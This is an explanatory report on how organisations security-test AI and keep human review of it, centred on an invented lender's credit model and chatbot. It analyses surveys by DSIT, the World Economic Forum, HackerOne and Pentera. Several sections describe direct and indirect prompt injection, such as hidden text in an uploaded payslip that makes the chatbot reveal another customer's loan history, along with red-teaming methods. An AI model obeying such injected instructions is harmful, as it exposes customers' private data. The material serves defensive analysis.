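# Security testing and human review of AI in organisations: what surveys and field studies show

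## What counts as security testing and as human review

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer customers, sort job applications and decide who gets a loan. Outsiders can manipulate these systems, and the systems can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Two practices address these problems. In security testing, people attack or probe a system to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. In human review, which laws usually call human oversight, a person can review, change or stop the system's decisions. Surveys of organisations give widely different results on both practices, partly because the same terms cover very different amounts of work.

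An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is a deployer, whether it built the system or bought it. An invented example is a consumer lender with customers in the EU and the UK. It has bought a credit model that uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to produce a score and a recommendation to lend or refuse. It also runs a customer chatbot built on another company's language model, a system that produces text in reply to text. The chatbot answers questions about loans, reads documents that customers upload and can look up a customer's account.

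### Testing the chatbot

The weakness most specific to the chatbot is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The lender's developers write a system prompt, the instructions that open every conversation, such as "answer questions about our loans" and "never disclose another customer's data". The software then adds the customer's message and perhaps the text of an uploaded payslip. Prompt injection works because the model receives all of this as one run of text, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from material to read.

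In a direct prompt injection, a customer might tell a lender's chatbot to disregard its earlier rules. In an indirect one, the attacker hides the instruction in something the model will read later, for example in white text on a white PDF page. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The damage from a successful injection depends largely on what the chatbot can access. If it can read only the lender's public web pages, the attacker gets a screenshot of an embarrassing reply. If it can open accounts, the attacker may get somebody's loan history. Under the code, organisations should therefore give an AI system only the permissions it needs.

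A security assessment is any check of an AI system's security, and much of it can be paperwork. The lender's purchasing team might send the chatbot's supplier a questionnaire about where conversations are stored, who can read them and whether anyone has tested the product. The answers are useful, and so is learning that a supplier can't give any, but completing the questionnaire doesn't involve testing the chatbot with hostile messages.

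In a penetration test, the lender hires specialists to attack the system within an agreed scope and list the weaknesses they find. The testers might try to get past the login, send malformed requests to the software behind the chat window, or plant instructions in an uploaded document to see whether the chatbot opens another customer's account, which is a form of prompt injection. If the scope covers the website and the database connection but leaves out the language model because it is the supplier's responsibility, the work still counts as a penetration test, but the lender won't learn from it whether the chatbot is vulnerable to prompt injection.

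Red teaming is more open-ended. Testers look for harmful or unintended behaviour as well as technical flaws, starting from a broad question such as "What is the worst thing this chatbot could do to a customer or the lender?" They may well use prompt injection, but they may also find failures that don't require a break-in, such as the chatbot coaching an applicant to overstate his income or promising an interest rate that the lender does not offer.

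Penetration tests and red teaming both count as security testing here, while the questionnaire counts only as a security assessment. A lender that had done nothing beyond the questionnaire could truthfully say in a survey that it assesses the security of its AI tools. Even a thorough test covers the system only as it was on the day of testing. The supplier may replace the underlying language model a month later, so the UK code recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

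### Reviewing the credit model

Human oversight of the credit model can take several forms, and they differ a great deal in how many decisions a person sees. Suppose that the lender receives 1,000 applications a day and that the model gets 40 of them wrong, by refusing people who would have repaid or accepting people who will not. (A real lender would not know which 40. It learns about bad loans months later, and about good customers it turned away usually never.)

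The lender could require a loan officer to approve every case. Five officers working seven hours each would then have about two minutes per application, including the time to open the file.

The lender could instead have the officers review a random sample of, say, 50 cases a day, with 42 minutes for each. On average, the sample would contain two of the 40 errors, and the other 38 would reach customers unreviewed. Such sampling protects few individual applicants. It is useful because the lender learns about the model, but only if somebody acts on the findings.

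In review on appeal, an officer checks a decision only when an applicant objects. This concentrates effort on people who think the model's decision was unfair, but it misses loans that the lender should have refused, because nobody appeals against an approval. It also misses applicants who do not know that they can object or do not bother.

Finally, an analyst could monitor the model as a whole, with the power to switch it off. She would track approval rates and defaults from week to week but never see an individual application. She might notice within a day that a faulty data feed has started lowering every score.

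A lender can combine these arrangements, and an organisation with any one of them might report in a survey that a human oversees its AI. But none of them ensures that the reviewer examines the case. An officer with two minutes per file can read the payslip or just click "approve" on whatever the model recommends, and the lender's log may look the same either way. Accepting an automated output without examining it is deference. Automation bias is a different problem, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. An officer can read the whole file, see a mistake in the income figure and still follow the score.

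Three measures help to distinguish this from the mere presence of a reviewer. Suppose the model gets 40 of the day's 1,000 decisions wrong, and the officers change 30 decisions, of which 10 were wrong and 20 were right. The override rate, the share of automated decisions that reviewers change, is 3%. The catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that they correct, is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false override rate, the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change, is 20 out of 960, or about 2%. In this invented case, review increases the lender's wrong decisions from 40 to 50. The override rate alone would not show that increase, and a low rate can result from either a good model or an inattentive reviewer.

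*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests as ways to audit human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about the tendency to over-trust AI and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period and researchers assess whether they detect its errors and override them accurately. A checklist is easy to use, but an organisation can pass it even if its overseers catch no errors. An empirical test measures whether oversight works, but it needs people trained in experimental methods, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat it after an update or a change of staff.

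### What the law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its oversight and cybersecurity requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Only one of the lender's two systems is in that class. In the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system that scores a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan is high-risk, but a customer-support system that helps people fill in the application is not, as long as it plays no part in the scoring. The Commission's guidelines on this classification are a draft dated 19 May 2026. They are not strictly binding, but the law firm Skadden expects them to influence regulators (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

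A credit model stays in the high-risk class even with a loan officer at the end of the process. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". In the Commission's examples, however, review does count to some extent for tools with a narrow task, such as one that only summarises medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information in them before deciding.

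The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which mainly concerns design. The provider, here the company that supplies the credit model, must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, override the system and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve every case, or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. For certain biometric identification systems, however, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

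Cybersecurity is also a requirement on the system in the European Commission's *Article 15*. A high-risk system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, it must include measures against corrupted training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not require the lender to commission a penetration test.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The lender must use the model according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the model's operation, and suspend use and alert the authorities if it has reason to think the model presents a risk. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls, normally for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses such a system on them. A financial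 institution that follows EU financial-services rules on internal governance thereby meets the monitoring duty.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the Act's division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. But when a lender uses an AI system, the lender employs the loan officers who review its output and decides how much time they have for each file.

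None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, giving the late arrival of technical standards that providers need as one reason. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. A system already in use before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the lender's credit model is in use before 2 December 2027 and its design stays much the same, these articles may never apply to it. The high-risk duties also did not yet apply when organisations described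 their practices to surveys in 2025 and 2026.

The UK's code of practice, published on 31 January 2025, covers the chatbot as well as the credit model. Its term for a deployer is "System Operator". It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but it is voluntary, so even the requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it. Under the code, the lender shall carry out a security risk assessment and due diligence on external components and suppliers. It shall test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support, and for security testing it should use independent testers with skills relevant to that system. The lender should also maintain the capabilities that make human oversight possible, and where it relies on oversight to control a risk, it shall verify and maintain the technical measures involved. The UK government therefore asks deployers to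 test, which the three EU articles do not, but it cannot penalise them under the code for declining.

### Kinds of evidence, and what a percentage is a share of

Four kinds of evidence help show how often deployers do security testing or human review. In self-reports, people or organisations describe their own practices. These can cover thousands of organisations at once but show only what respondents believe or are willing to say. Case records, such as the lender's log of scores and final decisions, show how often officers changed a real decision but usually not whether they read the file or were right. In experiments, researchers give reviewers cases with known errors. The results can show how many errors people catch and why they miss the rest, but the setting may not resemble a busy loan office. In inspections, a regulator or auditor goes through documents and questions staff. This can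 show whether a claimed practice exists, but only in the organisations inspectors visit, which they may have chosen because they expected trouble.

What a survey figure means depends partly on the sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw the people or organisations they approach. Anyone missing from the list cannot be selected. The technical report for the UK government's *AI cyber security survey* (2024) describes its sampling in detail. The research firm IFF bought 21,000 records from a commercial database of UK businesses. The database did not show which of them used AI, so interviewers had to ask. They called 10,924 businesses at least once and completed 350 interviews, a response rate of 3%, or 16% counting only calls that reached a definite outcome. They excluded another 1,059 businesses that neither used AI nor planned to.

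The firm aimed for 50 interviews in each of seven sector groups and deliberately included a higher proportion of large and medium-sized businesses than exists in the economy. Researchers often correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others, but the sample was too small. According to the technical report, the results do not represent UK businesses as a whole.

The base of a percentage is the group it is a share of. Of the 350 businesses that took part, 239 were using AI at the time and the rest only planned to. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of the 239 had tested the security of their AI. That is 25% of the businesses using AI, 17% of those interviewed, and 4% if the 1,059 that dropped out are also counted. If the survey had asked only businesses with some AI security practice about testing, and there were 100 of those, the published figure would be 60%.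 The base for the share of deployers that test their systems has to be the 239 businesses using AI.

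## How many organisations report checking the security of their AI

Two surveys in autumn 2025 covered what organisations do about the security of AI. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 24% of businesses that use AI, or may soon do so, had practices to manage its security risks. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents had a process to assess AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier.

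Both figures can be correct, because they describe different groups of organisations that were asked different questions. Both rely on organisations' own reports of security assessments or less strictly defined checks.

### One UK business in fourteen

The research company Ipsos carried out the UK survey between August and December 2025. It interviewed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, nearly all by telephone, speaking to the person most responsible for cyber security in each. Ipsos used random probability sampling, which means it chose at random which organisations on a list to approach. The survey excluded sole traders, most public bodies and businesses with no IT or online presence. Ipsos interviewed extra medium and large businesses, then weighted the answers to match UK businesses by size, sector and region. The results therefore represent UK businesses as a whole, unlike those of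 the UK government's smaller 2024 survey of AI users.

This was the first edition with a section on AI use. DSIT found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. A further 45% thought AI was not relevant to them. The security results cover only the first three groups, which together make up 31% of businesses. Of these businesses, 24% had security practices or processes for AI, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to.

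As a share of all UK businesses, 24% of 31% is about 7%, or one in fourteen. That is about 100,000 businesses out of roughly 1.4 million. The total follows from DSIT's estimate that 43% of businesses, about 612,000, had a cyber breach or attack in the past year.

Most of the other 93% say they have no AI to secure. But by the same multiplication, nearly 10% of all businesses use AI or are moving towards it and have no plans to manage its security, which is more than the share with practices in place.

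The results for charities are similar. A quarter use, are adopting or are considering AI, and 27% of those have security practices for it, which is again about 7% of all charities.

The 31% is too wide a base for the share of deployers with security practices, because about a third of it consists of businesses that are still adopting AI or only considering it. Many of those have nothing to secure yet. If none of them has any practices, all of the 7% comes from the 21% that already use AI, and the share among current users is about 35%. If they are just as likely to have practices as current users, the share is 24%. The true figure for deployers probably lies between the two. It could be lower than 24% if the most careful businesses are also the slowest to adopt, and a few of the businesses Ipsos interviewed at length said they were holding back because they wanted to deal with the risks first.

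The 24% is also subject to sampling error. According to DSIT's technical report, the weighting leaves the 2,112 business interviews with about as much information as 1,376 from a simple random sample. The margin of error for a result near 50% is then 2.6 percentage points either way. The 24% is based on fewer businesses. If weighting reduces the information from their interviews by the same proportion, the margin is about four points, for a range of 20% to 28%.

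The main release gives AI adoption by size of business: 39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones had adopted some AI tools. It does not divide the 24% in the same way. For other security practices, however, DSIT found very large differences by size:

| Share of UK businesses with the practice | Micro (1–9 employees) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
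| Formal policy covering cyber security risks | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% | 36% |
| Staff training on cyber security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% | 19% |
| Formal review of risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% | 15% |

The figures for all businesses are close to those for micro businesses because 81% of UK businesses, excluding sole traders, are micro. Another 16% are small and 3% are medium or large, according to official population estimates cited by DSIT. Medium and large businesses adopt AI about twice as often as the average business but still make up only about 6% of adopters. The 24% therefore almost entirely reflects businesses with fewer than 50 employees. It probably understates how often a bank or a hospital group manages the security of its AI, perhaps by a lot.

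### How 24% and 64% can both be correct

Timing does not explain the gap, because Ipsos was interviewing UK businesses during the same weeks as the World Economic Forum's survey (25 August to 1 October 2025).

The Forum and the UK survey questioned very different people. The Forum received 873 responses and kept 804, from 92 countries, after using background questions to check that participants were qualified. They included 105 chief executives, 123 other senior executives and 316 chief information security officers, who run an organisation's cyber security. Academics and security leaders from civil society and the public sector also took part. In the UK survey, only 3% of micro businesses had somebody in a specific IT role looking after cyber security. Usually the owner, the chief executive or another manager did it alongside their other work. An organisation that employs a chief information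 security officer already spends money on security, so it is likely to have more security processes than a shop with four staff.

The Forum also did not choose its respondents at random. Its methodology appendix describes no sampling frame and gives no response rate. The Forum thanks bodies such as the Cloud Security Alliance and ISC2, an association of security professionals, for contributing to the survey. These bodies probably passed the questionnaire to their members, who have a professional interest in the subject, and those with the most to report may have been the most likely to respond.

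The organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey are far from typical. Of these, 77% had adopted AI tools for cyber defence, for example to detect fraudulent emails. In the UK, 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools for any purpose.

DSIT considers it impossible to compare its current breaches survey with the earlier series of breaches surveys that the government published from 2012 to 2015, partly because the questions changed and partly because the earlier online sample was self-selected and leaned towards large businesses. Until 2025 the department also ran the Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey, which covered larger organisations. Although it shared some questions with the breaches survey, the government warns against comparing their results because the designs differ. The Forum's survey differs from the UK breaches survey more than either of these does.

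The two organisations also define size differently. DSIT classes a business as large if it has 250 or more employees. The World Economic Forum classes an employer as small if it has up to 1,000 employees and large if it has more than 10,000. A lender with 600 employees would therefore be large in the UK survey and small in the Forum's.

The mix of business sizes in a sample can change a survey's result considerably, even if no business behaves differently. In an invented example, 21% of AI-using businesses with fewer than 50 employees have a security process, and 69% of bigger ones do. A sample that mirrors the UK, with about 94 small businesses for every 6 bigger ones, would give an overall figure of 24% (0.94 × 21% + 0.06 × 69%). A sample with 10 small businesses for every 90 bigger ones would give 64% (0.10 × 21% + 0.90 × 69%).

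The real gap is unlikely to be so tidy, but the Forum's own results do vary by organisation size. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), the source of the 37% figure, reports that 31% of small organisations had a process to assess AI tools, compared with 46% of medium and 59% of large ones. The 31% falls within the 24% to 35% estimated above for UK businesses that already use AI. The two figures come from different questions and are a year apart, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the surveys disagree much less when the largest organisations are excluded.

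The Forum presents its 64% as a share of all respondents, while DSIT's 24% is a share only of businesses with some interest in AI. This narrower base raises the UK figure and makes the gap look smaller. With all businesses in the base, the UK figure would be 7%, but comparing that with 64% would be unfair to the UK businesses, most of which have no AI tools to assess. A narrower base would probably raise the Forum's figure only a little, since so many of its respondents' organisations already use AI.

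The difference in wording is harder to judge. DSIT reports on "practices or processes in place to manage the risks" from using AI, while the Forum asked about "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deployment. If the lender with the credit model and the chatbot forbids staff to paste customer records into outside AI tools but never examines the tools, it has a practice in DSIT's sense but no process in the Forum's. If it sends the chatbot's supplier a security questionnaire before buying, it can say yes to both. If it starts red teaming the chatbot only after launch, it has a practice in DSIT's sense but strictly should answer no to the Forum.

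Some of the organisations that Ipsos interviewed at length had looser arrangements. One small business said its only AI was a chatbot on its website, which it kept "very restricted". A charity had its staff use a closed-source AI tool because it believed this kept its data in-house. These are sensible ways to limit the damage from a failure, but neither organisation described assessing its tool's security.

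From the wording alone, then, we would expect the UK figure to be the higher of the two. But DSIT's introduction describes the topic as whether organisations had "specific practices" for the risks of AI, which could lower the UK figure. A business that puts AI tools through the same checks as any other software might reasonably tell DSIT that it has no specific practices for AI, yet tell the Forum that it has a process to assess them. The number of such businesses is unknown. It may be small, since only 22% of UK businesses consider cyber security to a large extent when they buy software, although 69% of large ones do.

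The gap is therefore most likely due mainly to differences in who was surveyed, including the size of their organisations. The UK figure is a much better guide to the typical deployer, which is small and bought its AI from someone else. The Forum's 64% better describes organisations with a security executive, though we can't tell from its method how representative it is even of those.

Neither figure is a good proxy for security testing. In the UK survey, 13% of businesses had done penetration testing of any of their systems in the previous 12 months. The share that had commissioned a penetration test of an AI system in that period cannot be higher, and is probably far lower, since only 21% had adopted AI.

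### Whether the rise from 37% to 64% is real

The World Economic Forum takes the near-doubling as a sign that "more organizations are introducing structured processes and governance models" for AI. That is plausible, because AI tools spread quickly in 2025 and security teams had another year to write procedures for them. But survey results can also change because of chance, different respondents or a different question.

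The World Economic Forum collected answers for the earlier edition in September and October 2024 and kept 321 of 409 responses. With random samples of 321 and 804 drawn in the same way from the same population, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points, so it is very unlikely to explain the actual difference of 27 points. This calculation doesn't help if the Forum reached a different kind of organisation the second time.

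The World Economic Forum's 2025 edition breaks down its results by size, which allows a partial test of whether the rise to 64% came from surveying larger organisations. The overall result in 2025, 37%, was so close to the 31% for small organisations that they must have made up more than half of the sample. If small, medium and large organisations had each made up a third, the same answers would have given 45%. If every respondent had come from a large organisation, the result would have been 59%, still below the newer figure of 64%. A shift towards larger organisations could therefore explain several points of the rise, but not all of it, unless the newer sample leaned heavily towards the very largest employers and these were well ahead of other large ones.

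The sample may have changed in other ways. It grew to two and a half times its earlier size, so it must have included new respondents. The methodology for the 2025 edition does not break down respondents by role, so readers cannot check whether security chiefs made up a larger share the second time.

Answers to an unrelated question give some reason for caution. The World Economic Forum has asked for several years whether organisations have changed their cyber security strategy because of geopolitical instability. The share saying yes fell from 87% in the 2024 edition to 59% in 2025, then rose to 66% in 2026. It seems unlikely that so many organisations stopped adapting to geopolitics in a single year, though the Forum's explanation, that a first wave of changes had passed, is possible. At the least, a movement of nearly 30 points between editions is not unusual in this series.

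The answer options raise a more serious doubt. The question has the same wording in both editions, but the Forum published only two answers for 2025, yes and no, and four for 2026: 40% of respondents reviewed AI tools periodically, 24% reviewed them once, 29% had no process and 7% did not know. The Forum's 64% combines periodic and one-time reviews, and its 36% for "no" includes the people who did not know.

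If respondents in 2024 could answer only yes or no, the newer version made it easier to say yes. For example, a security manager whose team looked at one chatbot before buying it, but has no written procedure, may well answer no when asked whether there is "a process in place", yet could truthfully choose "Yes, we review once" if that were an option.

The size of this effect depends on how the 24% with a one-time review would have answered a plain yes-or-no question. If all of them would have said yes, the comparable figure for 2026 is 64%, a rise of 27 points. If half would have, it is 52%, a rise of 15 points. If none would have, it is 40%, a rise of only three points, which is well within the range of chance. The last case is extreme, since at least some people with a one-time review would surely have called it a process. The middle case is plausible, though, and a different mix of organisation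 sizes could reduce the rise further. If the sample were also split evenly between small, medium and large organisations, the rise would shrink to about seven points.

There is even more reason to doubt the Forum's conclusion that the 40% with periodic reviews are "a clear sign of progress towards continuous assurance". The Forum published no figure for periodic reviews in its 2025 edition, so nobody can say whether they became more common. It is also unclear what respondents meant, because the question is about checks before deployment, and it is odd to call those periodic. Some may have meant that they recheck each tool every year, and others that they hold regular meetings to approve new ones. Only the yearly recheck could pick up changes that a supplier makes after the first check.

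DSIT's surveys, which keep the same method, show that security practices change slowly across businesses as a whole. The share that required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, rose from 40% to 47% in a year, one of the bigger increases. The share that carried out cyber security risk assessments went from 29% to 30%. Change can be faster among large businesses, where the share that required suppliers to hold a security certificate or accreditation rose from 21% to 41%, although that figure is less certain because only 155 large businesses took part in the latest survey. A real increase of 27 points among the Forum's respondents would therefore be exceptional but not impossible, particularly for a practice as new as checking AI tools.

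Reported assessment of AI tools probably became more common among the kind of organisation that answers the Forum's survey, but the published results cannot show by how much. "Nearly doubled" compares two samples, and there is no evidence that the same organisations changed what they do. The results give even less reason to think that small businesses made similar progress, since the UK survey had no AI questions before 2025.

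Another 38% of the UK businesses intended to introduce security practices for AI within 12 months. If they all did, the share with such practices would rise from 24% to 62%, close to the Forum's figure. Past results suggest that this is optimistic. Among small businesses, the share carrying out cyber security risk assessments rose from 41% to 48% in the 2024/2025 survey, then fell to 41% the following year.

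Ipsos is also carrying out the 2026/2027 edition of the *Cyber security breaches survey*, which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) has taken over from DSIT. If it repeats the AI questions with the same sampling method, it will show how many UK businesses report having done what they planned.

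## What the reported security testing consists of

The 24% and 64% from the two surveys of autumn 2025 are the shares of organisations that report some security practice or check for AI, which could be anything from hiring a red team to telling staff to choose better passwords. More detailed surveys suggest that smaller businesses often mean ordinary security measures by this, while most large companies say they test some of their AI systems but not all.

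### Firewalls, passwords and "don't know"

The UK government's AI cyber security survey of early 2024 is old for this subject, but its interviewers asked businesses to describe their practices in their own words. Of the 239 businesses using AI, 40% had security practices specifically for it, 47% had none and 13% did not know. Specific practices were less common among businesses that had bought off-the-shelf products (31%) than among those that had paid an outside company to develop AI for them (63%, though there were only 35 of these). Of another 111 businesses planning to use AI, half expected to have such practices once they started using it.

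Interviewers then asked the 150 businesses that had or expected to have AI-specific practices what these were. Businesses could give more than one answer.

| Practice | Share of the 150 businesses |
|---|---|
| Did not know | 29% |
| Firewalls for AI | 27% |
| Not sharing personal data with third parties | 19% |
| Employing an external provider | 9% |
| Logins or passwords | 7% |
| Policies on use | 7% |
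| Protection built into the software | 6% |
| AI-driven detection of attacks | 5% |
| Data protection risk assessment | 5% |
| Cyber Essentials certificate (a UK scheme for basic security) | 3% |
| Cyber insurance | 2% |
| Staff training on cyber security | 2% |

None of these is a test of an AI system. An external provider might carry out tests, or might only run the company's network. "Firewalls for AI" could mean ordinary firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic, or newer products that filter what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. Either could be worth having, but an ordinary firewall would do little to protect the lender's chatbot if an attacker hid an instruction in a payslip, because the file arrives through the same upload page as every genuine payslip. The lender won't know whether either kind stops an attack until somebody tries one.

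About 43 businesses (29% of the 150) said they had or would have security practices for AI but could not name any. Interviewers had asked for the person responsible for cyber security, but some respondents did not work in IT and may have just assumed that someone handled it. More than a third of the 150 were also still planning to use AI, which would make it hard for them to describe their practices in detail.

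Some businesses may have tested their AI systems even though the table has no category for such tests. People forget things when answering an open question, and the UK government's questionnaire gave interviewers only three ready-made categories, drawn from a pilot of 20 interviews: firewalls, keeping personal data from third parties, and AI-driven attack detection. Interviewers wrote down any other answers. The smallest category in the results is 2%, or three businesses, so if any respondents described testing an AI system, they were probably too few to get a separate category.

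Later in the same interviews, respondents heard a list of general security measures, and 33% of all 350 businesses said they had carried out penetration testing in the past 12 months. This question was not about AI, but some of the tests may have covered an AI system, since 10% of the businesses without AI-specific practices said their general security already included AI. The share of the 350 businesses that had penetration-tested an AI system therefore lies between almost none and a third. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because hardly any respondents mentioned testing when asked about AI.

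Even this may overstate how much security testing the typical AI user did in early 2024, because the survey had a low response rate and its unweighted sample included extra larger businesses. In the government's 2023 breaches survey, 11% of businesses in general had done penetration testing, a third of the share in this sample.

When interviewers asked these businesses whether they expected AI companies to build in particular security features, 39% said no and 33% were unsure.

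### What practitioners described

Two older studies questioned people who build or protect machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from data as the lender's credit model does. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, speaking in each to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

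The paper also presents these 22 as answering no to whether they secure such systems at all. That is a stronger claim than lacking specialised tools, because a team without them can still attack its own model by hand. Only three organisations answered yes, although the sample should have favoured security, since ten of the 28 were in the cyber security business and all had fairly mature machine-learning work. One organisation that rented its machine learning expected the provider to have made it robust. Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, described red teaming of machine learning as unexplored in industry outside Facebook.

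Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, came closer to asking about testing directly. Their questionnaire for 139 practitioners listed measures an organisation might take to secure its AI, including "security testing", documentation, guidelines and incident response. But the paper reports only how many measures each participant ticked, not which ones, so the share that tested is unknown. The average was 3.5 measures among the 40 participants who said they had knowledge of attacks on machine learning and 2.7 among the other 99.

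The participants were not a random sample either. Grosse and colleagues recruited them from their own contacts and from online communities, including one for users of a toolkit that tests models against attacks. The results still give some idea of why organisations take measures. Participants reported more of them if they had already experienced an attack, expected one soon or worked where machine learning had been in use for longer. Company size made no measurable difference, although it matters a great deal for security practices among UK businesses as a whole. This may be because every participant worked somewhere with people who build or study AI, and few small businesses have such staff.

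Since then, language models have changed what testers do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft tests its own products. One of its eight lessons is that testers can break an AI system without computing gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. Much academic research on attacks had relied on gradients. Another is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking, in which testers run a fixed set of questions and score the replies. Microsoft also found that automation helps testers test more widely, but that human judgement remains crucial.

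*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* shows what a company with its own red team can do, but it shows little about what a lender that bought its chatbot can do. Even well-equipped teams may be testing too narrowly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice concentrates on technical weaknesses in the models, whereas red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a whole project. At the lender, testers taking the narrower approach might spend a week looking for wording that gets the chatbot to access another customer's account. Testers taking the broader approach would also ask why a chatbot that answers questions about loans can access accounts at all.

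A language model can give different replies to the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating the security of AI systems, cites earlier research showing that most tools for testing language models treat each run as an isolated event.

Suppose that a hidden instruction in a payslip makes the lender's chatbot disclose another customer's loan history in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing the weakness. If attempts are independent, a tester who makes 20 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing it at least once, and needs about 60 attempts for a 95% chance. A tester who stopped after one try could truthfully report that the chatbot had passed, even though an attacker who uploaded 60 such payslips would probably obtain another customer's loan history.

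None of these three newer works counts how many organisations test their AI. Most of the recent figures on that come from companies that sell security testing.

### Surveys by companies that sell testing

HackerOne runs programmes in which outside researchers look for weaknesses in its clients' systems, often for a reward. IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) describes the company's survey of more than 300 security leaders in six countries, at organisations with more than $250 million in revenue. Two-thirds of them said they formally test at least 61% of their AI and machine-learning systems. Yet HackerOne reports that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing.

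These results are compatible if "comprehensive" means testing nearly everything. The article doesn't define the word, but it mentions a group that tests 91% or more of its systems. If that group is the remaining 11%, then about 55% of organisations test between 61% and 90% of their AI, and a third test less. Most large organisations would then be testing most of their AI, which is rather better than the article suggests when it opens by saying that most do not assess it systematically.

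HackerOne's main figure is a 28-point "AI Security Gap" between the growth of AI and the coverage of testing. It appears to be the 94% of organisations that run more AI systems than a year ago minus the 66% that test at least 61% of their AI systems. These percentages measure different things, and both count organisations rather than systems, so the difference between them is not the share of AI systems that go untested. An organisation that added one system counts the same towards the 94% as one that added a hundred.

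If every organisation stopped adding AI next year and tested exactly as much as before, the 94% would fall to zero and the gap would become minus 66 points, though just as many systems would be untested. If every organisation now above the threshold started testing all of its AI, testing would improve greatly but the gap would still be 28 points.

If 94% of these large organisations are adding AI and 66% test at least 61% of it, as they report, then between 28% and 34% are adding AI while testing less than 61% of it. The lower figure is 94 minus 66, and the upper figure is the share of all the organisations that fall below the testing threshold.

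The reported percentage also depends on how many of its AI systems a company knows about. Only 55% of HackerOne's respondents said they fully track "shadow AI", the AI tools that staff use without approval. If a company has 30 AI systems, knows about 20 and tests 14, it can report that it tests 70%, although the real figure is 47%.

Pentera sells software that automatically attacks a company's systems to find weaknesses. Its *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (Pentera, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior security and IT executives at US organisations with at least 3,000 employees. A research firm recruited them from a business panel in December 2025. Their organisations spend an average of about $300,000 a year on penetration testing, and all use AI to some extent.

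Three-quarters of these executives said they rely on existing security tools to protect their AI, such as those for laptops, cloud services and ordinary applications. Only 11% had tools made specifically for AI, though 64% were evaluating some. The much smaller organisations in the 2024 UK survey similarly reported general measures such as firewalls and passwords. Existing tools are useful because the database behind the lender's chatbot needs the same protection as any other database. But a tool that scans for malicious code may not detect a sentence asking the chatbot to ignore its instructions.

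Pentera reports that 52% of organisations include AI in the scope of their adversarial testing. But when it asked which AI-related scenarios organisations test, only 4% said they had not added any, which implies that 96% had added at least one.

The list of scenarios explains much of the difference. It included prompt injection, the takeover of AI services with too many permissions, and staff use of unapproved AI tools, but also phishing and impersonation with AI-generated messages. An organisation that sends its employees fake emails written by AI to see who clicks on the link is testing its employees, and it could count towards the 96% without having any AI system of its own.

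Between 45% and 72% of organisations tested each of the four scenarios, so the share that tested for prompt injection is somewhere in that range. These figures don't measure how thorough the testing was. When Pentera asked executives for the two biggest barriers to securing AI, 50% named a lack of expertise, 30% named unclear testing methods, and only 17% named a limited budget. Some organisations could therefore have answered yes after their security team spent just an afternoon typing hostile messages into a chatbot.

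According to Pentera, 44% of executives said their cyber insurer requires proof of penetration testing of their AI. This requirement probably leads to tests that would not otherwise happen, but it also gives a company that mainly wants the paperwork a reason to keep the scope small, for example by leaving out the language model.

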